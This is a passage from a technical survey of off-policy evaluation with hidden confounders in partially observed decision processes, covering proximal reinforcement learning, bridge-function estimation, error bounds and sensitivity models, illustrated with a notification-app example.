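The logging policy may depend on both parts of the state, which is far more realistic for an app or a doctor. The extra requirement is a suitable signal. Session length would not qualify if people had longer sessions at weekends whatever their mood, unless the evaluator compared weekends with weekends and weekdays with weekdays. The previous situation must also provide information about today's mood that today's situation does not.

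### Proximal reinforcement learning

Bennett and Kallus extended the first theorem to continuous observations and found another limitation. The theorem's formula combines a first-day record from one user with a second-day record from another. An estimate built directly from individual records would have to average over every such combination, and n users produce nᵗ of them over t steps. Bennett and Kallus's method, *proximal reinforcement learning*, gives each user in the log a single score, and the average of these scores is the policy value.

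The method uses a series of imaginary experiments, which Bennett and Kallus call interventional distributions. In experiment t, the target policy chooses the first t − 1 actions and the logging policy chooses the rest. Experiment 1 is the one that was logged, and in experiment H + 1 the target policy chooses every action. Neighbouring experiments differ only in which policy chooses one action, so getting from one to the next is a proxy problem with a single decision.

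Let Zₜ be the action-side proxy at step t, Wₜ the outcome-side proxy and eₜ the action that the target policy would take. Yₜ stands for the reward at step t plus an estimate of everything that follows. With Eₜ and Pₜ for averages and probabilities in experiment t, the two bridge equations are

- outcome bridge: Eₜ[hₜ(Wₜ, a) | Zₜ, aₜ = a] = Eₜ[1{eₜ = a} · Yₜ | Zₜ, aₜ = a]
- action bridge: Eₜ[qₜ(Zₜ, a) | Wₜ, aₜ = a] = 1 / Pₜ(aₜ = a | Wₜ)

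The term 1{eₜ = a} is 1 if the target policy would have taken action a and 0 otherwise. The outcome bridge therefore predicts future reward, excluding actions that the target policy would not take. The action bridge serves as a one-step importance weight.

The evaluator starts at the last step, where Y_H is simply the final reward, and works backwards:

Yₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + Σₐ hₜ(Wₜ, a) + qₜ(Zₜ, aₜ) · (1{aₜ = eₜ} · Yₜ − hₜ(Wₜ, aₜ)).

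In words, the outcome at one step is that day's reward, plus the predicted value of the next day's situation, plus a weighted correction for errors in the prediction. (Bennett and Kallus also allow later rewards to count for less.)

The correction averages to zero when the outcome bridges are right, so a hand calculation can leave it out. For always sending, the second-day bridge is 0.8 after a long session and −0.2 after a short one. A user who returned after the first day and then had a long session therefore has an outcome of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Among users notified on the first day, this outcome averages 1.16 for those with a long previous session and 0.74 for the others. Solving the first-day equations gives bridge values of 1.38 and −0.22, and the policy value is

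0.6 × 1.38 + 0.4 × (−0.22) = 0.74.

The same steps for the policy of always holding give 1.69 and 0.19, and a value of 1.09. We don't need to list whole histories, because the bridge at each step summarises the future.

Repeating the recursion all the way back to the first step produces the doubly robust formula:

V(π) = E[Σₜ (ηₜ₊₁ · rₜ + ηₜ · Σₐ hₜ(Wₜ, a) − ηₜ · qₜ(Zₜ, aₜ) · hₜ(Wₜ, aₜ))].

Here ηₜ is the product of the action bridges up to step t − 1, and it is zero if the user ever received an action that the target policy would not have taken. The first term is a weighted reward, as in ordinary importance weighting. The other two terms add the predicted value and subtract a weighted version of the same prediction. If the action bridges are correct, these two terms cancel on average, so a bad prediction does not bias the estimate. In the notification example, correct outcome bridges likewise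 make up for bad action bridges. The weights ηₜ also let the evaluator use logged data to imitate the imaginary experiments.

These weights can be more extreme than the true importance weights. In the example, the second-day action bridge for sending is −0.5 after a long first-day session and 9.5 after a short one, and the first-day bridge is 0 or 6.25. About 2 per cent of users end up with a weight of 59 and another 5 per cent with a weight of −3, whereas the largest weight in the calculation with known propensities was 25. The weighted returns still average to the correct 0.34.

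### What each choice of proxies lets the target policy use

The independence condition for proximal reinforcement learning requires that, given the hidden state, the action-side proxy Zₜ be independent of the action the target policy would take. A target policy that uses the proxy violates this condition, so it cannot use any information the evaluator uses as Zₜ. Bennett and Kallus describe three ways to make this tradeoff.

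| Action-side proxy | Outcome-side proxy | What the target policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation, action and reward | Current observation | Current observation only |
| Observation from k steps ago | Current observation | The k most recent steps |
| One part of the current observation | The other part | Everything except the first part, past or present |

The simplest proxies are the previous and current observations. They suit a policy that people need to understand, such as Bennett and Kallus's example of a rule for managing sepsis that doctors could audit because it depends only on the patient's present condition. Relying on the present alone is more awkward for an app. A rule such as "stop after three ignored messages in a row" depends on history, so these proxies cannot be used to evaluate it unless the current observation already includes a count of ignored messages.

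Using an older observation as a proxy lets the policy depend on recent history, which would help with a robot that has to combine several camera views to know where it is. But the evaluator can no longer include the old action or reward in the proxy, and the hidden variable must cover the user's state at two dates. Two possible moods become four combinations, which two session lengths generally cannot distinguish. The proxies also become less closely related as the gap between them grows. If the notification service kept sending every day, a difference between two groups of users would shrink to 0.6 of its size each day, leaving 13 per cent after four days.

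Splitting the current observation avoids both problems if the log contains two separate readings of the same moment. One reading can be something the company measured during logging but will not have later. Bennett and Kallus mention test scores collected only for a study, expensive sensors, and sensitive information that a policy cannot ethically use. An app could survey users every day about how tired they were of its messages, use the answers as the action-side proxy, and evaluate a policy that runs without the survey. Splitting the observation can also work when moods do not persist.

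Whichever option the evaluator chooses, the bridges must exist. For the simplest option with finitely many states, Bennett and Kallus show that they exist if there are at least as many observations as states, no state's distribution of observations is a mixture of the other states' distributions, and different previous states have distinguishable effects on the current state under the target policy. The last condition holds if the transition matrix for every action is invertible. The notification example meets this condition, but a service with an action that left all users in the same mix of moods would not, since yesterday's session would then provide no information about today's mood.

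### How well do real users fit?

Bennett and Kallus describe their condition on observations as ruling out "invisible" aspects of the state, but people probably have some. Suppose each notification makes users a little numb to the app, lowering their chance of returning the next day by 0.1 without changing their sessions. The true second-day value of always sending falls from 0.34 to 0.24, but the weight-matrix estimate is 0.40. The estimate is too high because numb users are more common among those with a long first-day session, which tilts the line.

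This habit can be inferred from the log because yesterday's action determines it. If the evaluator compares only users notified on both days, everyone in the comparison is equally numb to notifications, and the estimate is 0.24. However, this restriction shrinks the group with a short first-day session from 17 per cent of users to 4 per cent, and habits that build up over weeks would require splitting the log by weeks of actions.

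A growing intention to cancel a subscription is harder to deal with, because the record of actions does not determine it. Software cannot respond directly to an intention that leaves no trace, so the intention may not confound today's action. But if earlier messages helped to form it, yesterday's events affect tomorrow's reward through the intention, which the measured state omits. Looking at several days together may reveal more. Rawat describes a 2023 method whose functions take future observations as inputs and use past ones as the action-side proxy. With two possible session lengths, three days of sessions can form eight patterns, but the extra patterns help only if people who intend to cancel eventually behave differently.

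Recommendations can also change the next observation directly. Someone who finishes an episode of a series because an app suggested it may watch the next one tomorrow, whatever their mood. In the notification example, suppose users who dealt with a message yesterday have less left to read today, so their chance of a long session falls by 0.1 in both states and nothing else about them changes. The true second-day value of always sending is still 0.34, but the estimate drops to 0.06 because the method counts the shorter sessions as evidence of weariness. Comparing only users who had the same action yesterday makes the estimate correct again, as long as the log records whatever changed the observation.

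The recommender is probably the most common source of violations. In Bennett and Kallus's basic model, as in the first theorem, only the hidden state influences the logged action. A real recommender uses the recorded history and may also use live signals that nobody stores. In the notification example, the service may react to yesterday's session but not to today's session, which is the outcome-side proxy.

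Suppose the service halved its chance of notifying anyone who had just had a short session. Short sessions would then be rarer among notified users than their mood alone would explain. The first-day estimates would be 0.27 for sending and 0.61 for holding, against true values of 0.40 and 0.50. The estimates rank the two actions correctly, but the gap between them is more than three times the true gap.

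### Conditioning on the record or enlarging the state

An evaluator can deal with a recommender that reads the record by making every comparison among users with the same recorded situation. Bennett and Kallus allow for such a context variable in their theory. Miao, Qi and Zhang (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models*, build their method around it. Their logging policy may depend on both the recorded situation xₜ and the hidden state, and their bridges satisfy

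E[qₜ(Wₜ, xₜ, aₜ) − rₜ − vₜ₊₁(Wₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₁) | Zₜ, xₜ, aₜ] = 0.

Here qₜ is an outcome bridge for the total future reward, unlike the action bridge above. The term vₜ is the average of qₜ over the actions the target policy might choose in situation xₜ. The evaluator sets v to zero after the last step and solves the equation by working backwards from there, as in the calculation that gave 1.38 and −0.22. The history before step t can serve as Zₜ.

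Today's session is now part of the context and can no longer serve as Wₜ, so the evaluator needs an additional proxy for the user's mood, one that the service did not use. The log must also cover every combination of current session, previous session and notification decision. If the service halves its notifications after short sessions, only 5.5 per cent of users get a notification after a short session, and the evaluator must split that group further by previous session.

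Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, extend this approach to continuous actions, such as choosing a dose, and to processes without a fixed end. The previous recorded situation and action serve as the action-side proxy, and the target policy can use only the current recorded situation. They suggest that in medicine, the separate outcome-side proxy could be the choice of doctor or hospital, or information that becomes available only after treatment.

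Their application shows how hard that proxy is to find. Li and colleagues use a German panel study of families to look for ways to improve long-term satisfaction with a relationship. The action can be the time someone spends with their family, and the suggested outcome-side proxies include housing, working environment and education. The working environment is a doubtful choice because the method requires the proxy to be unrelated to the action once the evaluator accounts for the recorded and hidden state, and a demanding job directly limits the time a person can spend at home. Education is less likely to change with the action, but it changes so little from year to year that it can hardly track a changing mood.

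The alternative is to enlarge the hidden state until it includes everything the service looked at. The logged action then depends only on the state, as the original theorem requires. But if the observation is just the recorded part of this larger state, a hidden part with even two values makes the number of possible observations smaller than the number of states, which violates the theorem's assumptions. For example, 50 recorded situations and two moods make 100 states but only 50 different observations.

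*Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding* (Venkatesh, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2025) studies a sender who repeatedly tries to influence a receiver. The receiver has a hidden trait and beliefs that change as messages arrive, much like a user of a recommender. The method includes the recorded history in the state, takes past and current observations as proxies, and uses the weight matrices to calculate the sender's expected reward under a new strategy. Since the observation covers only part of this expanded state, the matrices are unlikely to have the inverses that the theorem assumes. The paper describes a warehouse application but does not test the method on data.

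Venkatesh and Malikopoulos met the same difficulty in their 2025 work on model-based learning, which fits a model of how rewards and situations arise and then plans with it. Their simulated intensive-care unit has four recorded levels of severity and two hidden risk profiles that never change. The full state therefore has eight possible values but only four possible observations, so the simulation cannot satisfy the paper's invertibility assumption. The learned policy earned about 1.4 per cent more than a policy from a naive model.

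Their method also corrects only part of the confounding. It uses proxies to estimate rewards, but its model of what happens next still averages over the patients the doctor chose for each treatment. In the notification example, a planner with perfect reward estimates would still predict that 58 per cent of users are receptive at the start of the second day of always sending, when the correct figure is 40 per cent.

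*Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2026) uses a more complete correction introduced by Hong, Qi and Xu (2024). One set of bridges recovers rewards and another recovers the next observation, so the model of how observations change is no longer biased by how the logging policy chose actions. Chaining the bridges gives a continuous counterpart of the weight-matrix formula. The target policy can use the whole recorded history, while the evaluator uses that history and an extra measurement from before the first action as the action-side proxy.

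For a new app user, the extra measurement might be an answer to a sign-up question. The answer has to reflect the same hidden state that influences the first decision, and the rest of the history has to remain informative about that state as it changes. The 2026 simulation has only two steps and tests how well the method predicts the observation after the first action, so it does not show how accurately the method would estimate a policy's value over many steps.

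## How well can bridge functions be estimated, and how much data do they need?

The notification example used exact percentages, so its bridge values were exact. Percentages from a real log are noisy, and the log has far more than two kinds of session, so an evaluator has to fit each bridge as a function. Ordinary regression fits the wrong function, and methods that fit the right one can need a very large log.

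### Fitting a bridge with a critic

Among users who got a notification on the first day, the outcome bridge h has to satisfy E[h(W) | Z] = E[r | Z], where W is the current session and Z the previous one. This means h must predict the right average return rate for each group defined by the previous session. Regressing returns on the current session gives the actual return rates of notified users by current session length, which are 0.65 after a long session and 0.32 after a short one. Using these rates as the bridge puts the value of always sending at 0.52 instead of 0.40.

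*Minimax estimation* starts from an equivalent form of the bridge equation:

E[(r − h(W)) · f(Z)] = 0 for every function f.

For each candidate h, the algorithm finds the function f that makes the left side as large as possible. Bennett and Kallus call f a critic. The algorithm then picks the candidate whose largest violation is smallest:

ĥ = argmin_h max_f Eₙ[(r − h(W)) · f(Z) − λ · f(Z)²].

Eₙ is the average over the log, and the penalty λf² keeps the critic from growing without limit. With λ = 1/4 and two groups, the largest violation is the average of the squared group errors.

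| Candidate for sending | After long session | After short session | Squared error per user | Largest violation | Value of always sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.52 |
| Outcome bridge | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |

The regression predicts individual users better, but its errors depend on the length of the previous session. It underestimates the return rate by 6 percentage points after a long session and overestimates it by 12 points after a short one. A critic that is positive for one group and negative for the other detects this pattern.

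The critic can do this only if f can take different values in the two groups. If f had to take the same value in both, the critic would miss the regression's errors, because they average zero over all notified users. But a critic that is too flexible can fit noise. With only 100 notified users, the true bridge would have a violation of about 0.006 by chance, nearly as large as the regression's 0.007.

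*A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shi, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) recommends a linear or kernel-based critic, because the inner maximum then has an exact formula. The bridge function can be more flexible, such as a neural network. The paper's guarantee requires that the candidate bridge functions include a solution of the bridge equation and that the critic can represent every candidate's error pattern.

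For a horizon of H days, Bennett and Kallus fit 2H functions in sequence, starting with the action bridges from the first day to the last, then the outcome bridges from the last day to the first. Each fit uses earlier fits as inputs, so errors can accumulate. Bennett and Kallus suggest that fitting all the functions at once might help.

### What weak proxies cost

A problem is *ill-posed* when very different solutions fit the data almost equally well. Bridge equations become ill-posed when the proxies contain little information about the hidden state.

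In the earlier case, the previous session was long for 52 per cent of receptive users and 48 per cent of weary ones. The outcome bridge is still 0.8 and −0.2, and the regression still gives 0.52 for always sending. But the regression's largest violation drops from 0.007 to 0.00003, because the two groups of notified users now contain nearly the same mix of receptive and weary users. It takes about 23,000 notified users for the noise in the violation to fall to that level.

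A small violation therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate bridge. Bennett and Kallus need accurate bridges for their theory, so they assume a limit on ill-posedness or a smoothness condition on the bridge. Shi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by bounding the error in the policy value directly, since a bridge can be badly wrong in ways that don't affect that value. Their bound is the root-mean-square size of the weight bridge (their version of the action bridge) times the root-mean-square violation.

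The proxies still have to be good enough to keep the weights small. In the original example, the action bridge for sending a notification is 0 or 6.25, and its root-mean-square is 2.5 if users without a notification count as zero. With the weak proxy, the bridge is −44 after a long previous session and 50 after a short one, and its root-mean-square, calculated the same way, is 33.

For a single day, the large-sample formula gives the following standard errors for the value of always sending, with a log of 10,000 users.

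| Information in the log | Standard error | Users needed for a standard error of 0.013 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored propensities | 0.007 | 2,900 |
| Two good proxies | 0.013 | 10,000 |
| One good and one weak proxy | 0.18 | 1.8 million |

With good proxies, this evaluator needs about 3.4 times as much data as it would if the propensities were known. With the weak proxy, it needs about 180 times as much data as with good proxies.

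### Double robustness and cross-fitting

When an estimate combines the two bridges and both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the *product* of their errors. Bennett and Kallus require this product to shrink faster than 1/√n, which holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 users, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so two bridges that are each off by about 0.1 add a bias no larger than the sampling noise. Flexible machine-learning methods can often reach these rates when the problem is not too ill-posed.

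The requirement is stricter over several days. The weight on day 5, for example, is a product of action bridges from earlier days, so Bennett and Kallus also require the products of action-bridge errors from different days to be small.

An estimate can also be inaccurate if the evaluator fits the bridges and averages the scores on the same users. A flexible bridge partly fits the noise in those users' returns, so the correction term underestimates the bridge's errors. *Cross-fitting* prevents this. The evaluator divides the users into, say, five groups, fits the bridges on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until each user has a score from bridges fitted without their data.

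Venkatesh and Malikopoulos compared cross-fitting with a single split, which fits preliminary quantities on half the data and the bridge on the other half. In their two-step simulation, cross-fitting cut the mean-squared error of the predicted observation from 0.175 to 0.096 with 120 samples, and from 0.077 to 0.025 with 1,920. With 480 samples, cross-fitting had an error of 0.052, lower than the single split's error with 1,920. Their estimator is not doubly robust, and they leave that extension to future work.

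### One weight per day instead of a product

Multiplying action bridges over days quickly makes the weights very uneven. In the notification example, the average squared weight for the policy that always sends is 6.25 on the first day and 69 on the second. With the true propensities, it would be 3.1 and 13.

Bennett and Kallus expect the variance to grow roughly as H² if the bridges stay the same size, and faster if the proxies get weaker. This looks too optimistic, because the bound they rely on multiplies together the largest action-bridge values from every step. Even when a coin toss decides each day whether to send, the action bridge for sending can be 2 every day, and the average squared weight then doubles daily.

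Shi and colleagues avoid the product for systems whose dynamics and policies stay the same over time. Their weight bridge w depends on the previous observation z⁻ and the action, and satisfies

E[w(z⁻, a) | u, a] = ω(u) / b(a | u),

where ω(u) is how common state u would be under the target policy, relative to the log. Future days count for less, by a factor γ per day. A reward then gets one weight that accounts for the whole past.

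In a long log of the notification service, 43 per cent of users are weary on a typical day, compared with 75 per cent in the long run under a policy of always sending. A notification to a weary user should therefore count 1.73 × 5 = 8.7 times, and one to a receptive user 0.44 × 1.25 = 0.55 times. The weight bridge that averages to these numbers is −8 after a long previous session and 26 after a short one. These weights are large but don't grow with the horizon.

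The matching value bridge v(z, a) is an outcome bridge for all future reward, multiplied by the chance that the target policy takes action a. With z⁺ for the next observation, Shi and colleagues build three estimators:

- The *value-based* estimator averages Σₐ v(z, a) over the observations that users start with.
- The *marginalised importance sampling* estimator averages w(z⁻, a) · π(a | z) · r over the log and divides by 1 − γ.
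- The *doubly robust* estimator adds to the value-based one a correction, the average of w(z⁻, a) · [π(a | z) · (r + γ Σₐ′ v(z⁺, a′)) − v(z, a)], divided by 1 − γ.

When the bridge functions are unique and the evaluator fits them well enough, the error of the doubly robust estimator shrinks like 1/√n. Under these conditions, the estimator also has the smallest possible large-sample variance if there are finitely many states and observations. Uniqueness is a strong condition in this finite case because it requires exactly as many possible observation values as hidden states.

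### Tests with a known answer

Checking these estimators requires knowing the true policy value, so both teams used simulators. The simplest test by Shi and colleagues had two states, two observations and two actions. The logging policy chose the action that matched the hidden state with probability 1 − ε, and the target policy chose at random. Each log held 10,000 trajectories of 100 steps. The naive estimator treated the observation as the full state.

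| ε | True value | Bridge estimate | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.94 | 5.01 | 7.0 |
| 0.50 | 4.99 | 5.008 | 5.004 |
| 0.75 | 5.03 | 5.07 | 3.008 |

At ε = 0.5 the action is unrelated to the state, and both methods work. In the other rows the naive error is about 2, and its sign depends on which actions the logging policy favoured.

Their next simulation had a continuous hidden state that moved up or down with each action, and an observation equal to the state plus noise. The logs had 2,000 trajectories of 100 steps, and the baseline was LSTDQ, a standard linear method for fully recorded states. The two methods did about equally well when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. At 1 or more, the bridge method was clearly better, and only its error kept falling as the log grew. An evaluator may therefore have little reason to use bridges when the log is less confounded.

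Shi and colleagues also used CartPole, a standard control problem in which a cart balances a pole. They either added noise to the four state variables or hid the cart's position, and collected 200,000 samples from a policy that used the true state. All three bridge estimators outperformed the corresponding methods without bridges. However, the cart follows fixed physical laws, and its position and speed are much easier to infer from observations than a person's beliefs are.

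Bennett and Kallus tested much shorter trajectories. Their noisy-observation task has three states, two actions and three steps, and the observation shows the correct state with probability 0.8. They drew 100 logs at each of six sizes, from 200 to 10,000 trajectories, and evaluated three target policies. The comparison methods were the plain average reward, an MDP fitted to the observations, and a direct estimate from their generalisation of the weight-matrix formula.

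Bennett and Kallus's doubly robust estimates approached the true values as the logs grew. The MDP estimates stayed biased for two of the policies and were nearly right for the third, but Bennett and Kallus attribute that near match to luck. The direct estimator's formula is correct, but it did very poorly because it has to combine records from different users. The doubly robust estimates varied more than the MDP estimates, and Bennett and Kallus acknowledge that the variance can be high even in this small problem with around 1,000 trajectories.

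### The sepsis simulator

The other experiment by Bennett and Kallus is closer to a practical decision. A simulated doctor treats patients with sepsis over three steps, choosing at each step whether to use each of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and a ventilator. The reward at each step ranges from −10 to 1, with 1 for a patient who is stable without treatment. The logging policy uses patients' true diabetes status and follows the best possible policy, except for a 10 per cent chance of a random choice. For a quarter of patients, the log always shows no diabetes, whether or not they have it.

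Bennett and Kallus fitted an MDP to one such log, took the policy that looked best in it as the target, and evaluated this policy on 50 new logs of 10,000 patients each. Its true value was −2.275, worse than the logging policy's −1.799.

| Method | Mean estimate ± standard deviation | Root-mean-square error | Correctly ranked below the logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges, best single setting | −2.370 ± 0.597 | 0.599 | 82% |
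| Bridges, automatic setting | −2.459 ± 0.182 | 0.258 | 100% |
| MDP | −1.261 ± 0.054 | 1.015 | 0% |
| Average logged reward | −1.799 ± 0.025 | 0.477 | – |

The MDP estimate was the most precise of the three estimates of the new policy's value, but it ranked the new policy incorrectly against the logging policy every time. This is to be expected when someone chooses a policy using a confounded log and then tests it with the same method on another log from the same source, because the errors that made the policy look good recur in the new log.

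The bridge method had 81 possible combinations of settings. The "best single setting" row uses the combination with the smallest error, which nobody could pick without knowing the true value. The automatic procedure, which can be used in practice, computes all 81 estimates, discards those outside the range of observed rewards and takes the median of the rest. It worked because bad settings usually gave obviously wrong estimates. Bennett and Kallus caution that choosing among estimates this way complicates any confidence interval.

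The proxies in this experiment are the recorded diabetes indicators at the previous and current steps, compared among patients with the same other readings. They cannot distinguish a diabetic patient with a hidden diagnosis from a patient without diabetes, because the simulator hides a patient's diabetes at every step or at none. The simulator also does not meet Bennett and Kallus's condition for their simplest case, which is at least as many observations as states. It has 2,880 states and 1,440 observations. That condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the mismatch may account for some of the remaining bias of −0.18. The correct ranking is encouraging, though it comes from one target policy over three steps.

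### Error rates for confounded logs

Simulations like these don't show how the error grows with longer horizons or more kinds of observation. *Breaking the Order Barrier* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives finite-sample bounds on the error in the policy value for confounded POMDPs with finitely many observations and actions. Leaving aside the dependence on the numbers of possible observations and actions, the bound is of order T^1.5/√n under certain rank conditions, where T is the number of steps and n the number of trajectories. It improves to T/√n if the situations that the target policy produces are not too rare in the log.

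The dependence on O and A is far more important, and it differs with the target policy:

- if the policy uses only the current observation, the error is of order (T/√n) · √(OA)
- if it uses the whole history, the error is of order (T/√n) · (OA)^(T/2).

With 10 observations, 2 actions and 6 steps, the extra factor is √20, or about 4.5, for the policy that uses only the current observation and 20³, or 8,000, for the fully history-dependent policy. Because the error falls only with the square root of n, the history-dependent policy would need 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as many trajectories to reach the same bound. The bound for the simpler policy has the best rate known for an MDP with a finite number of recorded states, so in this respect confounding worsens the bound surprisingly little.

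### Unconfounded logs and future-dependent values

The bridge methods above assume that the logging policy responded only to the hidden state, so they do not cover an unconfounded log in which the service reacted to today's session. The difficulty in such a log is the long product of weights, which Hu and Wager shorten by weighting only the recent past. *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) replaces the product with a function fitted to the data.

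Let V(u) be the expected future reward of a user in state u under the target policy. A *future-dependent value function* g takes as its input F, a short stretch of the log that begins with today's observation and includes the next few actions and observations. Its average in each state has to equal V:

E[g(F) | u] = V(u).

The future F serves as a proxy for today's state, and the recent history H serves as the other proxy. With F′ for the stretch that begins tomorrow, g solves

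E[(π(a | z) / b(a | z)) · (r + γ g(F′)) − g(F) | H] = 0.

Each equation contains the weight for a single day. The evaluator fits g with a critic that depends on the history, then averages g over the logged users' first few days to get the policy value. For a policy that always sends, evaluated over two days of the coin-toss log with only today's session as the future, g is 1.38 after a long session and −0.22 after a short one. The outcome bridge had the same values in the confounded log, and they again average to 0.74.

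F can cover several days when a single session has too few values to separate the hidden states. The history must also distinguish the states, and the log must include every state that the target policy would produce.

Uehara and colleagues evaluate policies with short memories, which they say are common in practice. Deep Q-networks, for instance, chose each move in Atari games from the last four frames.

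### When the past and future say enough

A longer future gives more information, but it can also make g enormous. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that one obvious choice of g, the sum of future rewards times all the future importance ratios, satisfies the definition but brings back the exponential weights that the method was supposed to avoid. A standard matrix solution also becomes enormous when the future is fairly random, because every particular long sequence is then very rare.

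Their remedy is to treat the future as evidence about the state. Suppose an evaluator considers a user equally likely to be receptive or weary, then updates after seeing today's session. On average, the evaluator will assign a probability of 0.69 to the user's true state, whichever it is. If the evaluator also sees the day's action and whether the user then returned, the average rises to 0.77 in the coin-toss log. It would be 0.5 if the future carried no information about the state and 1 if the future revealed it exactly. Zhang and Jiang arrange these probabilities in a matrix Σ, with one row for each true state, and build a g that stays moderate as long as Σ has a moderate inverse in the directions that matter, a condition they call *outcome coverage*. If the future reveals the state exactly, g never exceeds the largest possible total reward.

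*Belief coverage* is the corresponding condition on the past. It requires the histories in the log to lead to sufficiently different beliefs, where a belief is the probability of each hidden state given a history. If every history left a user 56 per cent likely to be receptive, the evaluator could not tell how receptive and weary users differ, however informative the future observations were.

When both kinds of coverage hold, the amount of data needed to evaluate a policy that uses only the current observation grows polynomially with the horizon. The guarantees weaken quickly as the policy's memory gets longer.

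### Why reusing logged histories is not enough

Zhang and Jiang proved in 2025 that model-free methods that query the target policy only on logged histories can need exponentially large logs, even when no state is hidden. Future-dependent value functions are one such method, so a better algorithm of the same kind could not fix this.

At each step the logging policy chooses L or R by a fair coin. Only the choice at step H − 1 affects the reward, which is 1 for L and 0 for R. Before step H − 1, two target policies both choose L if they have not yet chosen R. At step H − 1, after an unbroken run of L, one chooses L and the other chooses R. The two policies behave identically after any history that contains an R.

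When deployed, one policy always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. A model-free method can tell them apart only if the log contains the unbroken run. With H = 30, that run has 28 choices and occurs once in about 268 million trajectories. In nearly every log of realistic size, the two policies look the same, so the method must give both the same estimate, which is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

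The example is trivial to solve by writing down the rules and following each policy through them. It is difficult only because the method is restricted in where it can query the policy. The same difficulty applies to model-free methods for confounded logs, because choosing actions by coin toss is a special case of a logging policy that can depend on the hidden state.

### When fitting a full model succeeds

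The *model-based* method that Zhang and Jiang analyse avoids this limit by running the target policy inside a fitted POMDP. It takes a list of candidate POMDPs, removes those in which observations say too little about the state, and picks the one that makes the log most probable. The error is at most of order

H² · C² · C_eff · √(log(|M|/δ) / n),

where |M| is the number of candidate models and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures how poorly observations reveal the state, and C_eff measures how much worse the fitted model is in the situations that the target policy produces than in those in the log. If the two policies are the same, C_eff is 1.

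The bound is polynomial, but its powers are high, so doubling either the horizon or C multiplies the required data by 16. In the coin-toss log, C is 2.7 when the observation is a single session and 1 when the observation reveals the state, so by this bound using a single session requires about 50 times as much data. Including the action and the user's return in the observation lowers C to 1.8 and the factor to 11.

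The guarantee requires candidate models with the right hidden states, as well as either informative single observations or a logging policy that ignored the past. Nobody knows how many hidden states a user has, and adding extra ones to be safe can invalidate the guarantee. Zhang and Jiang construct two candidate models that treat every sequence of past actions as a separate state. One reproduces the real world perfectly. The other differs only in what follows an unbroken run of action R, so the two fit equally well unless the log contains that run. A user model with too many states can likewise match every record and still make arbitrary predictions about a user's thirtieth notification in a row.

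The guarantee holds again if every candidate model has states that its own observations reveal, even if real observations do not reveal the real states. The error then includes a term for how badly the best candidate fits the log, and more data does not reduce that term.

### What this means for personalised systems

A recommender that uses months of clicks, or an assistant that uses earlier conversations, is a history-dependent policy. The earlier system that produced the log usually was one too, and a single click or message reveals little about a user's mood or beliefs. Personalised systems therefore tend to combine a history-dependent logging policy with a state that can be inferred only from several observations. Zhang and Jiang (2025) left this case open and suspected it was intractable.

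A company can make the problem easier by evaluating a policy with a shorter memory. Suppose a notification rule used only the length of today's session and the number of recent messages ignored, from 0 to 4, giving ten possible observations. If the app records the count as part of each day's observation and the rank conditions hold, the factor in the bound by Kuang and colleagues over six steps is 4.5 instead of 8,000. But the estimate would apply only to the simplified rule, so it would not show any benefit or harm that comes from the full system using what a user did months ago.

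## What can be concluded when no valid proxy exists?

Without valid proxies, an evaluator can usually give only a range for a policy's value. To narrow the range, the evaluator must assume something about how strongly the hidden state influenced the logged actions, how long that influence lasted, or how the actions affected the reward. Many of these assumptions are reasonable for accidents and equipment failures but not for people whose moods depend on the system's past actions.

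### The range without assumptions

On the first day of the notification example, half of the users got a notification and 58 per cent of them returned. The log does not show how many of the other half would have returned after a notification. If none of them would have, always sending is worth 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29, and if all of them would have, it is worth 0.29 + 0.5 = 0.79. The same reasoning puts always holding between 0.16 and 0.66. Both ranges contain the true values of 0.40 and 0.50, but they overlap, so they don't show which policy is better.

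More data would not help. With two actions and a reward between 0 and 1, the range of possible average rewards for each action is as wide as the share of users who got the other action. The two widths add up to 1, so the ranges always overlap or touch.

Longer horizons widen the ranges. Only 5 per cent of users got a notification on all of the first five days, so the range for the fifth day's return rate under a policy of always sending is 0.95 wide.

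### Limiting the influence of the hidden state

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, narrows the range by limiting how far the true propensity can be from the fitted one. It compares their odds, where the odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. For a chosen number Λ of at least 1, the model assumes that in every hidden state

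1/Λ ≤ [b(a | u) / (1 − b(a | u))] ÷ [b̂(a) / (1 − b̂(a))] ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, there is no confounding. In the notification example, the fitted propensity is 0.5, so its odds are 1. The true odds of a notification are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for receptive users and 0.25 for weary ones, so the true strength of confounding is Λ = 4.

The limit on the odds also limits the importance weight 1/b(a | u), which has to lie between

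1 + (1/b̂(a) − 1)/Λ and 1 + Λ(1/b̂(a) − 1).

At Λ = 4, each notified user's weight is between 1.25 and 5. The weights must also average 1 over the whole log, where users without a notification have weight zero. Notified users who returned make up 29 per cent of the log, and notified users who stayed away make up 21 per cent.

The evaluator finds the lowest possible value of always sending by giving the returning users the smallest weight, which yields 0.29 × 1.25 = 0.36. The users who stayed away then need a weight of about 3, which is within the model's limits. For the highest value, the users who stayed away get the smallest weight. They account for 0.21 × 1.25 = 0.26 of the total, so the highest value is the remaining 0.74. Without the requirement that the weights average 1, the upper limit would be 0.29 × 5 = 1.45, which is impossible for a return rate.

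| Λ | Possible propensities | Always send | Always hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
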